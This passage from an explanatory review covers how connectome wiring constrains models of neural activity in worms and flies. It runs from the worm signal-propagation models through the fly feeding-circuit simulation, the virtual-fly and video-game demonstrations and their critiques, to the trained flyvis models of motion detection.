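As in the control-theory equation for crawling, *x* is activity, *u* is the stimulus and *B* shows where it enters. *A*ᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron *j* on neuron *i* one time step later. It can take any value that fits the recordings if the wiring diagram has a connection from *j* to *i*, and must otherwise be zero.

The researchers fitted the model to some worms and tested it on others by stimulating simulated neurons and comparing the results with the real responses. Because the real responses vary from worm to worm, no model could match them perfectly. The model's predictions matched them 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. The model also used the activity of some neurons to predict the activity of others it had no recordings of.

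Creamer and colleagues shuffled the connectome, keeping the same number of connections but changing which neurons they joined, and refitted the model. It did much worse, although it had just as many adjustable connection strengths. The real wiring must therefore contain information about the responses that a random network of the same size lacks.

How can this be true if synapse counts predict so little? Suppose neuron X excites Y with a strength of 0.5, Y excites Z with a strength of 0.6, and X also inhibits Z directly with a strength of 0.3. Stimulating X changes Z by

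−0.3 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0

once both effects have arrived. An experimenter who looks only at the total response would call X and Z unconnected, although a synapse joins them. If Y excites Z with a strength of 0.9 instead, the total is +0.15, and if the strength is 0.2, the total is −0.2. All three cases have the same wiring diagram. If one removes the synapse from X to Z, Z still responds to X through Y, which is how the model explains many responses between cells that have no direct connection.

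In a stable linear network, the total effect of one neuron on another is an entry in the sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, where *A* contains the strengths of the direct connections and its higher powers account for indirect routes. The wiring diagram shows which entries of *A* are zero. By Dvali and colleagues' count, it rules out about 91% of the possible connections between head neurons, which makes the remaining strengths much easier to estimate. But it does not give those strengths, and without them the sum can take almost any value.

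It is less clear why Creamer and colleagues' model did so much better than the one Randi and colleagues fitted to the same wiring. Scoring probably explains part of the gap, because Randi and colleagues compared their model with a perfect match, while Creamer and colleagues compared theirs with the reproducibility of the data. The models also differ, since Randi and colleagues kept several assumptions about how synapses work, while the newer model is simpler and learns more from the recordings.

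Creamer and colleagues also found that adding connections beyond the connectome did not improve the predictions, so peptides seem to contribute little. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer was more cautious, saying that extrasynaptic signaling may be very important for an individual connection and that variation between worms could hide some of it. The model may also predict responses correctly for the wrong reason, because the head is so densely connected that a model can often reproduce a peptide signal by strengthening a chain of synapses that carries little in the real worm. The 92% figure therefore supports the wiring as a constraint, but it is weak evidence that any particular signal goes through synapses.

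The fitted model is also hard to interpret. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the source of the causality is hidden inside the model. He suggested testing it on the sensory system, where biologists understand many of the pathways. The model also predicts neural activity in nearly motionless worms, and does not yet predict what a worm will do.

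Modelers can now test their models against the signal propagation map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates, one at a time, the simulated neurons that control crawling and compares the results with the measurements of Randi and colleagues. Without any stimulation, the model's forward neurons settle at a higher activity level than its reversal neurons, which agrees with an earlier finding that the worm's network favors forward movement.

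This experiment can't simply be repeated in the fly, because its brain has far too many pairs of neurons to test one by one. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose combining experiments and statistics to estimate efficiently how strongly the fly's neurons affect each other, again with a linear model.

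## How taste triggers feeding in the fly, and the simulated flies of 2026

Nobody has a map of how signals propagate through the fly brain, so simulations of it have to rely mostly on the wiring. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a very simple model that gives every neuron in the adult brain map the same properties. Most of the predictions they could test held up in live flies. In 2026 a company put this model into a virtual fly body, and hobbyists connected a newer wiring map to video games. These later simulations look much more like a living animal, but the wiring accounts for less of what they do.

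### One rule for every neuron

Many fly neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell and activate its synapses. The leaky integrate-and-fire model is a simplified account of how a neuron produces spikes. Each neuron has a voltage that rises with excitatory input, falls with inhibitory input, and leaks back to a resting value when the input stops. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, and its voltage returns to the resting value and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

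In the version Shiu and colleagues used, the voltage *v*ᵢ of neuron *i* follows this equation:

20 ms × d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = *g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *v*(rest))

The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45, so a neuron at rest must gain 7 millivolts to fire. The term *g*ᵢ is the input from other neurons. Whenever neuron *j* fires, *g*ᵢ changes, after a short delay, by

(sign of *j*) × 0.275 millivolts × *W*ᵢⱼ

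and then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. *W*ᵢⱼ is the synapse count from the map.

A single spike has little effect at these settings. A spike arriving through ten synapses raises *g* by 2.75 millivolts, but *g* decays so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 0.4 millivolts. A lone spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Since most connections in the fly brain have fewer than ten synapses, a simulated neuron usually fires only when many spikes reach it close together.

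The signs follow the FlyWire convention that neurons releasing GABA or glutamate are inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues treat all other neurons as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin. Nearly everything else in the model comes from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. The only number they tuned was the gain of a single synapse, 0.275 millivolts, which is the same throughout the brain. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

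The simulated neurons are silent until the researchers make some of them fire. In a typical run, they pick a group of sensory neurons, make them fire at random times at a chosen average rate, and count the spikes in the rest of the brain for one second. They repeat each run 30 times.

### From sugar to the proboscis

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the jointed mouthpart that it eats with. Taste neurons on its legs and at the tip of the proboscis send signals to a region at the bottom of the brain, which also contains the motor neurons for the proboscis. One of these, MN9, lifts the largest segment. This movement is easy to see, so experimenters can use it to infer that MN9 probably fired.

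A brain map that stops at the neck works well for studying the feeding circuit, because it includes both the circuit's sensory and motor ends. Biologists had also already worked out much of the circuit by recording from single neurons and switching them on. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* describes a local network in which the signal crosses three or four synapses between taste neuron and motor neuron.

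Shiu and colleagues stimulated the simulated sugar neurons on one side of the head. MN9 and several other proboscis motor neurons fired, with MN9 firing more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behavior of real flies, which curve the proboscis toward the side where they taste sugar.

Only 45 of the 127,400 simulated neurons fired when the sugar neurons fired 10 times a second, and only 455 fired when the rate was 200 times a second. To find out which of these matter for feeding, the researchers stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone, and 47 of them made MN9 fire. They then silenced each of the 200 while stimulating the sugar neurons. Silencing any one of 14 of the 47 reduced MN9's firing by at least 20%.

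They also ran simulations with the connection strengths shuffled at random. Sugar made MN9 fire in only 1 of 100 of these simulations, compared with all of them in the real wiring. The comparison somewhat favors the real wiring because they had tuned the gain on it. Even so, it shows that a network with the same number and range of connection strengths doesn't pass sugar signals to MN9 by default.

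### How the predictions held up in live flies

The sugar response alone is weak evidence because the researchers tuned the model to produce it. So they also tested other predictions, mostly by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies.

| Experiment | Prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on each of 106 cell types in the feeding region | 11 types lift the proboscis | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
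| Ten cell types known from earlier work to respond to sugar and trigger extension | All ten respond; eight drive MN9 | All ten respond and all trigger extension |
| Silence six cell types while the fly tastes water | Fewer flies extend the proboscis | True for five |
| Silence five other cell types that respond to water | No change | True for four |
| Switch on taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e during a weak or strong sugar taste | Suppress the response to weak sugar, but not fully to strong sugar | Both true |
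| Switch on two groups of touch neurons in the antenna | Only one group strongly activates the grooming neuron aBN1 | True |

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because it includes the screen of 106 cell types in the table's first row, most of which do nothing to the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" for all 106 would have been right 87% of the time, and the model was right 95% of the time. Without this screen, Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84%. The more impressive result within the screen is that 10 of the 11 cell types the model predicted would move the proboscis did so.

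The model's prediction for the Ir94e taste neurons was unexpected, because earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model they reduced MN9's firing, and switching them on made live flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. In both the model and the flies, bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response even to strong sugar, but the Ir94e neurons did not.

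The antenna experiment shows why it can help to simulate a network instead of only tracing paths through it. Flies groom their antennae when touch neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model only the first group activated aBN1 strongly, though the synapse counts suggest both would, and recordings from live flies showed the same. The researchers traced the difference to three neurons that the second group excites and that probably inhibit aBN1. When they silenced these three in the model, the second group activated aBN1, but nobody has yet tried this in a fly.

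The model also predicted that water and sugar share much of their pathway. At stimulation levels that drove MN9 equally, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. Tests in live flies supported this prediction. Silencing the sugar neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to plain water, a response biologists had linked only to the water neurons.

### Why such a crude model works, and where it should fail

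The fly simulation succeeded on a less detailed test than the one a similar worm simulation failed. Randi and colleagues built the worm simulation from synapse counts and estimated signs, and its predictions of how strongly each neuron affects each of the others were worse than guessing the average. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether one motor neuron in the fly fires at all, and they warn that their model's firing rates are probably wrong.

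The route is also short and consists largely of neurons that excite one another, so a strong input at one end has a good chance of reaching the other. Hunger acts mainly on the sugar neurons and some of the cells directly after them, so the researchers account for much of its effect by setting the sugar neurons' firing directly. The model therefore shows how taste drives the proboscis in a hungry fly, but a fly that has just eaten has the same wiring and may ignore the same sugar.

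The predictions did not depend much on the exact gain. When it was raised or lowered by 30%, and the sensory input was adjusted to compensate, between 85% and 88% of the predictions were correct. Making inhibition 50% weaker or stronger had a similarly small effect. These tests changed whole classes of synapses together, so they don't show how much errors in individual synapse counts matter.

Whether a connection excites or inhibits mattered much more, and there is no reliable way to tell this for glutamate connections across the whole brain. When the researchers assumed that glutamate excites, bitter taste and the Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the share of inactive cell types that it wrongly predicted would move the proboscis rose from 1% to 16%.

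Shiu and colleagues list what the model leaves out:

- the shapes of neurons and the differences between their receptors
- gap junctions
- neurons that signal without spikes
- neuropeptides and other neuromodulators
- internal states such as hunger
- the ongoing activity of neurons that receive no stimulus

The model's lack of baseline activity explains one of its errors. In live flies, a cell type named Phantom triggers proboscis extension, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom appears to inhibit Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, a neuron that drives MN9. If Scapula is normally active, Phantom can release Roundup from inhibition by quieting Scapula. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model should fail in the same way for any circuit that works by lifting a constant inhibition.

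Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for the response to sugar and can trigger it, but the model predicted neither. The researchers suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides. When they reduced the activity of a gene in Usnea needed to process neuropeptides, the flies responded less, much as they did when Usnea was silenced. The model probably missed Usnea because the wiring doesn't show what these cells release.

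Shiu and colleagues also expect the model to do poorly when exact timing matters. Walking is one example, since six legs have to move in a coordinated rhythm. Later simulations of whole flies had to get that rhythm from another source.

### A brain model in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and starts to eat. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project more modestly, as mainly an integration of existing models. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly with 87 joints, published by another group. Eon added an existing trained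 model of the fly's visual system.

The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The program activates taste neurons in the brain model when the virtual fly touches sugar, and touch neurons of the antennae when virtual dust builds up on them. It then converts the activity of a few neurons into commands. MN9 triggers feeding, the cell types DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, and oDN1 sets the walking speed. The last three are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons.

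The model has no nerve cord, so its wiring cannot move the legs. Instead, NeuroMechFly moves them with controllers that its developers trained to imitate the walking of real flies, and the brain model determines only how fast the fly walks and when it turns. Eon chose by hand how much each neuron's activity should affect the movement. It says the visual system activity shown in the video is "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

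Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* accepts that connecting the brain and body models was useful engineering, but argues that replacing the connectome with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) would produce much the same video. It also points out that NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown a similar-looking fly without a connectome.

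In the video, trained controllers produce the movements that make the fly look alive, but the brain model's wiring probably selects feeding in response to sugar and grooming in response to dust. Nobody wrote a rule connecting the sugar neurons to MN9. That link comes from the wiring, and it almost always disappeared when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths.

Some of the publicity also overstated the evidence for the brain model. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes a claim that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That figure matches the result for the 106 cell types, but that result concerns one movement of the proboscis, and always predicting no movement would have scored 87%.

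Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues responded with a deliberately absurd model. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, they posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), which describes a fly body controlled by the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. They connected the body's 148 position sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network learned, by deep reinforcement learning, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The training rewarded the network for matching the leg movements of real flies.

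The resulting fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. The researchers never adjusted the worm network, so all the learning happened in the artificial network that took its activity as input. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well if its activity was rich enough for the trained network to use. Realistic movement is therefore not evidence that the connectome behind it matters.

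The sphinx differs from the model Eon describes, because Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand and used controllers trained beforehand. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports instead that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts. But both models have a similar problem, since each includes a trained component that already encodes how flies walk. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network might generate a walking fly if connected to the body in this way. He added that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model was better than that. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

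Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested testing such models by swapping in a randomly connected connectome and checking whether the behavior persists. For Eon's fly, the test would have to look at when the fly feeds and grooms, because its way of walking would hardly change. Others have had to work from Eon's description. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* recounts rebuilding part of the system in about three days and complains that Eon had not released its code.

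### Flies that play video games

More virtual flies appeared in September 2026, within days of the release of MaleCNS, the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes several projects by software developers. Alex Wormuth connected the map to the 1993 shooter game *Doom*, Jessica Paquette used it to play *Super Mario 64*, and others tried *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. In Paquette's video, Mario jumps around and keeps bumping into walls.

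In Wormuth's version, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a program converts the network's activity into button presses. The developer has to decide which neurons receive which part of the picture and which activity counts as "move left". Because MaleCNS lacks the lamina, even a developer copying the fly's own vision would need to fill in that stage.

Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) quotes Wormuth as explaining that damage in the game triggers stimulation of two dopamine-releasing cells as reinforcement. Real flies use dopamine in learning, but activating these cells is not enough to make a simulated fly learn. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, for instance, activating them would only excite the neurons they connect to. The program also needs a rule for how dopamine changes the strength of synapses, and a wiring diagram does not contain one.

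The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code of these projects and concluded, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that most of the projects whose code he found don't show a full loop from sensing to movement. The developer of the *Beat Saber* demonstration acknowledged that it had trained too heavily on a single track and did not work on others. It also made little use of the picture, so it seems to have learned one sequence of movements rather than how to respond to the blocks.

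In other projects, the developers trained a decoder, a flexible program that reads the connectome's activity and chooses the actions. The connectome then mainly turns the game's images into complicated patterns of activity, and the decoder learns which buttons to press for each pattern. The sphinx used the same arrangement, and a worm's connectome worked just as well there.

Others used backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, to adjust the connectome itself. The connection strengths then come from training on the game, though the pattern of connections may still come from the fly. Mineault thinks such projects are fun but the connectome is "beside the point". Leong's claim that the games validate the map's usefulness in the real world therefore goes too far. A fairer test would train the same decoder on a shuffled connectome and compare the scores.

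Mineault is much more positive about the map itself, because it includes the nerve cord. A simulation could in principle follow signals from the brain through the cord to the neurons that move the legs, without a trained controller in between. He calls this a potential game changer, though he thinks getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### Replacing the trained controllers

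A team at Janelia is working toward the same goal, starting with the body. HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly made of 67 parts and 66 joints, with 102 separate ways to move. It walks and flies realistically, but its controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, and the commands that steer them do not come from a simulated brain. The team hopes to add muscles, tendons and realistic senses, and to control the body with a real neural network such as the one in the nerve cord.

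Without a trained walking controller, the simulated cord would have to produce the rhythm of the legs itself. Some evidence suggests that the wiring can help. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that one team found a network of three neurons in the cord that produces the oscillating activity a fly needs to walk. Another team used the connectome, along with light to activate neurons, to identify a second circuit that produces rhythmic movement without signals from the rest of the body. Both results were preprints when The Transmitter described them.

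Even if the cord produced a working rhythm, a modeler would still have to connect it to the body. That requires knowing which muscle each motor neuron pulls on, how much force a spike produces, and how each sense organ responds when a leg bends. *The digital sphinx* argues that researchers have matched only some of the thousands of sensory and motor neurons in the fly maps to their counterparts in the body. If a trained network fills in the rest, it may learn to walk without using the fly's own solution.

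## How the fly sees motion

The fly simulations described so far either left the wiring untrained or attached a trained controller to it. Modelers can also keep the connections recorded in the connectome and train only the properties it doesn't record, such as how quickly each cell responds. This approach has worked best for the part of the fly's brain that detects movement, where the wiring and a plausible guess about the circuit's purpose were enough to predict the responses of many of its neurons to light. The review *Connectomes* reports that in the other senses, wiring maps have more often completed and confirmed existing circuit models than produced unexpected ones.

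### Comparing a delayed signal with an undelayed one

A detector that measures light at a single point can register that the point got brighter, but not which way the bright object was moving. A direction-selective cell, which responds to only one direction of motion, has to compare the light at two or more points at different times.

Suppose a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to travel between two points, one above the other. Light at the lower point excites a cell immediately, and light at the upper point inhibits the same cell after a delay of 50 milliseconds.

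| Edge moves | Excitation arrives | Inhibition arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 ms | 50 + 50 = 100 ms | The cell responds before the inhibition arrives |
| Down | 50 ms | 0 + 50 = 50 ms | The two cancel |

Without the delay, the two signals would arrive 50 milliseconds apart in both cases, and the cell would respond to both directions. A cell could instead respond strongly only when a delayed and an undelayed excitation arrive together. Biologists call the first method null-direction suppression and the second preferred-direction enhancement.

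A connectome shows which points in the visual field a cell's inputs come from, but not how long each input is delayed, which depends on the electrical properties of the cells. So the wiring suggests which cells could detect motion but doesn't show how they do it.

A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 units, each looking at a slightly different point. Behind the eye, the optic lobe repeats nearly the same small circuit, called a column, for each unit. ON cells in the optic lobe respond to increases in light, and OFF cells respond to decreases. The first direction-selective cells on the pathway inward from the eye are T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, labeled a to d, that prefer different directions of motion. T4c, for example, prefers upward motion.

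### Training a network with the fly's connections

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of 64 cell types in these motion pathways, released as flyvis. To build it, the team combined two partial maps of the optic lobe, assumed that every column has the same wiring, and repeated the circuit across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

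Many of the real cells do not spike, so the model lets each cell release transmitter in proportion to its voltage. The voltage *V*ᵢ of cell *i* follows an equation of this form:

τ × d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = *V*(rest) − *V*ᵢ + light + sum over *j* of (sign × strength × *W*ᵢⱼ × [*V*ⱼ]₊)

*W*ᵢⱼ is the synapse count, and [*V*ⱼ]₊ equals *V*ⱼ when *V*ⱼ is positive and zero otherwise. Only the photoreceptors receive light. The time constant τ sets how slowly a cell reacts, so differences in τ can supply the delays that motion detection requires. The sign of each connection comes from data on which transmitters and receptors the cells make.

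That leaves τ, *V*(rest) and the strength of a single synapse as unknowns. Cells of the same type share the first two, and all connections between the same two types share the third. The model therefore has 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if the wiring were also unknown. The taste model by Shiu and colleagues used a single gain for the whole brain, but flyvis has one for each pair of connected cell types.

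To set these numbers, the researchers assumed that the circuit's purpose is to estimate motion. They ran the model on clips from *Sintel*, an animated film that computer-vision researchers use to test motion estimation. A small artificial network, the decoder, converted the simulated neurons' activity into an estimate of how each part of the picture was moving. Training used gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error in this estimate, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it.

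The digital sphinx showed that a trained decoder can account for most of a model's performance. Lappalainen and colleagues limited this risk by giving their decoder the simulated neurons' activity at only a single instant. The decoder could not compare the present with the past, so any information about motion had to come from those neurons.

The researchers trained 50 models, which ended up with different settings, and compared the ten that did best on the task with recordings from 26 earlier studies. They had not used these recordings in training. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types prefer increases or decreases in light, and the models' median prediction was correct for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones, and that the cells that provide their input are not direction-selective.

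In the best-performing group of models, T4 detects motion much as in the example above. It receives fast excitation from the center of its view and delayed inhibition, mainly from a cell type called Mi4, from one side. For T4c, which prefers upward motion, the inhibition comes from above. Recordings from real T4 cells show the same arrangement, with null-direction suppression and no preferred-direction enhancement. For Tm4, a cell that provides input to T5, the models predicted the opposite of the real response to a flash of light.

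This is impressive because nobody told the model how the fly detects motion. But the researchers chose the task knowing that the circuit detects motion, and they could check the mechanism because others had already found it. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, said that most published models had so far made predictions about simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

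Flyvis also makes new predictions. In the models, T4 cells that prefer the same direction excite each other, which strengthens their response when the whole scene moves. The models also suggest that the cell type TmY3 belongs to a second motion pathway, separate from T4 and T5.

### What the wiring and the training each contributed

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested models with the full wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns. These models still predicted which cells respond more strongly to increases in light and which to decreases. They predicted direction selectivity poorly, so that result required the training.

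Models trained with only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, also predicted activity poorly. Models with the individual connections but not the synapse counts could predict which cells are direction-selective, but not which direction each prefers. Models could predict the response to light and dark only with the signs of the connections (excitatory or inhibitory).

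The model also depends on the neurons being sorted into the correct types. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and doing the same for T5, did not make the model worse. But when the researchers gave all excitatory types one shared set of properties and all inhibitory types another, it performed about as badly as a model with random values.

### Two solutions to one task

When the researchers compared how T4c behaved in all 50 models, they found three groups:

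| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The errors of the first two groups of models differ by less than 0.4%, although their T4c cells prefer opposite directions of motion. In the fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 an OFF cell, and the second group reverses them. The task barely penalizes this mistake, probably because the decoder trains along with the circuit and can learn to treat T4c activity as a sign of downward motion.

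The same degeneracy makes it hard to work out how the worm generates its crawling rhythm, but in the fly one recording resolves much of it. If an experimenter finds that T4c cells prefer upward motion and discards the models that predict otherwise, the remaining models also predict the responses of Mi4 and Mi9 correctly.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) used one simulated network as a stand-in for the brain and gave a second network the same connections but unknown cell properties. According to Dhawan's (2026) summary in *FlyHack*, connectivity alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but adding recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can.

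A chain of three cells shows why. Suppose A excites B with an unknown gain *g*₁, and B excites C with an unknown gain *g*₂. If the task requires C to be six times as active as A, it tells us only that

*g*₁ × *g*₂ = 6

Gains of 2 and 3 satisfy this, and so do gains of 1 and 6, but B is twice as active in the first case. Recording B therefore determines both gains. Recording A or C adds no information, because the experimenter already knows their activity.

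The wiring matters because it rules out other routes. If A might also excite C directly, recording B would give *g*₁ but not *g*₂. The result applies when the connections are known and the experimenter can record the cells that distinguish the remaining possibilities. In a simulation, the right settings are also certain to be among those the model can take. That may not be true for a real fly, because flyvis leaves out gap junctions and neuromodulators.

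Lappalainen and colleagues used simulated networks to test when wiring and a task are enough to predict neurons' responses without any recordings. They built artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, then trained copies given only the pattern of connections, not their strengths. When the original network had 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation between its neurons' responses and those in the copy was 0.85. With 80%, it was 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. Brains are sparsely connected and synapse counts provide rough estimates of strength, so the fly's visual system is a favorable case.

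### Do the explanations hold up?

Dhawan tested how much the explanations drawn from flyvis depend on the choice of model and method. Using the 50 models that Lappalainen and colleagues released, Dhawan applied techniques from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an artificial network's behavior by its internal computations.

The ten models ranked best in the release resemble the fly more closely than the full set does. Each model has eight T4 and T5 subtypes, which makes 400 preferred directions across the full set. Of these, 190 lie within 45 degrees of the fly's, when about 100 would by chance. Among the top ten, 51 of 80 do. This supports the finding of Lappalainen and colleagues that models with a lower task error tend to be more realistic. But Dhawan, Karaneen and colleagues (2026) retrained such models and found that similar task performance does not reliably identify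 the ones that match experiments.

The models also rely on different cells. Silencing the output of T4 and T5 nearly abolished the motion estimate in 40 of the 50 models, but two models still estimated motion well without them. This test somewhat exaggerates the importance of T4 and T5 because it also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs.

Dhawan then kept only the 32 cell types of the textbook motion pathways, from the photoreceptors to T4 and T5. Just four models preserved the usual direction tuning in most of the T4 and T5 subtypes. Adding other cells to a smaller core, one type at a time, restored the tuning in 25 models. All 25 solutions included Mi1, and 23 included TmY15, which is outside the textbook pathways.

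A mechanism found in one flyvis model may therefore not appear in the next, even though both have the fly's wiring.

Conclusions also depend on how a connection is removed. A researcher can set its current to zero or replace it with an average, which disturbs the network less. Dhawan first used the average current during the movie under test and searched for small sets of connections that could estimate motion. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections, but only three of these sets contained any route from the photoreceptors to the decoder. The averages had carried information about the movie into the network, so most of the sets seemed to estimate motion without any input from the photoreceptors. Using averages from other movies avoids this leak.

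Researchers often use mathematical shortcuts to estimate the importance of every connection at once. One shortcut's estimates correlated well (0.87) with the measured effects of replacing connections one by one when Dhawan designed it for the same kind of replacement. When the shortcut assumed that connections were set to zero, the correlation was 0.13. It still tended to rank the important connections above the others, but its estimates of their effects were nearly useless.

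Dhawan also compared flyvis with ordinary artificial networks trained on the same task without the fly's wiring. Both kinds produced the reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern swaps light and dark at each step and seems to go backward. But neither reproduced the response of real flies to a stationary sawtooth pattern of brightness, which makes them turn as if it were moving. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would show this response, but only three did for each of the pattern's two orientations, and none did for both. Because the ordinary networks also produced the reverse-phi illusion, producing it is not evidence of a fly-like circuit. The comparison doesn't show that wiring is irrelevant, though, since the ordinary networks differ from flyvis in other ways too.

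### Real and shuffled wiring

If the fly's wiring is good for detecting motion, a network with that wiring might learn the task faster than one with random wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, at first found a clear advantage. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring.

However, both networks had started from settings trained on the real wiring. When they started from the same untrained settings, the difference in error almost vanished. The real network was still slightly less active, which might save energy in a brain, but this advantage also disappeared against a stricter null wiring in which every neuron kept its numbers of inputs and outputs. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) likewise finds that settings trained on the real wiring put other wirings in flyvis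 at a disadvantage.

Dhiman's result is good evidence against the original comparison but weak evidence that the wiring doesn't matter. Dhiman's tests trained the networks for only ten steps, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs for 250,000. The errors stayed close to 0.5. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, a network that always answered zero would score about the same, which would mean that none of the networks had learned much. The stricter null was also quite similar to the fly. It was made with 250,000 swaps, each changing two of the 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the connections stayed the same.

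In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) tested the whole-brain connectome on tasks other than motion. They connected it to a model of the eye, let training reduce the strength of each connection or change its sign, and read the answer from the Kenyon cells, neurons in the mushroom body. The trained network distinguished blue from yellow almost perfectly. It was 64% accurate at telling circles from stars, where guessing gives 50%. When it had to choose the color with more dots, it was 64% accurate at a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and 85% accurate at 5 to 1.

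The real wiring did slightly better than two null wirings that preserved the lengths of its connections. One of these kept every neuron's partners and shuffled only the synapse counts, so the counts seem to carry some useful information.

But random wirings without that restriction did better than the real one, reaching about 70% on shapes. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's brain is efficient for the amount of wiring it uses. Their results only partly support this, because one of the better random networks had the same total length of wiring as the fly, with fewer connections that were longer on average. Long connections probably helped because signals in the model can take only three steps from the eye before the answer is read out.

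### Reading function without a simulation

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), H. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, tried to predict what cells do by inspecting the diagram, without simulating or training anything. More than 200 types of cell are confined to an optic lobe, and physiologists had recorded the visual responses of less than 20% of them. Seung chose cells that nobody had recorded, so he could not fit his predictions to known results.

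Seung's main example is Dm3, a group of three cell types. Their strongest input comes from Tm1, a cell type that occurs once per column and responds to darkening at a single point. Seung mapped which Tm1 cells connect to each Dm3 cell. A typical Dm3 cell has branches in many columns but gets strong Tm1 input from only three, which lie in a straight line. If the cell adds up these inputs, it should respond best to a dark bar along that line. The lines of the three Dm3 types point in different directions, so together the three types could detect the orientation of edges.

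Seung found similar lines, roughly at right angles to those of Dm3, for three types of TmY cell. Each Dm3 type connects mostly to cells that prefer other orientations and probably inhibits them, which would sharpen their preferences. TmY cells mostly excite others of their own type, which might help the fly see a broken contour as continuous.

Seung was less sure about what happens further along. A cell called LC15 receives input from all three TmY types, and earlier recordings show that it responds to bars of any orientation, as expected. Another, LC10e, receives input from two TmY types. It could detect corners if it needs both inputs at once, or respond to either orientation if one is enough. The wiring diagram does not show how much input the cell needs before it responds, so it leaves both possibilities open. Seung also warned that indirect excitatory routes might make the real cells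 respond to longer lines than he predicted. He thought a simulation might not help yet because too many of its settings would be guesses.

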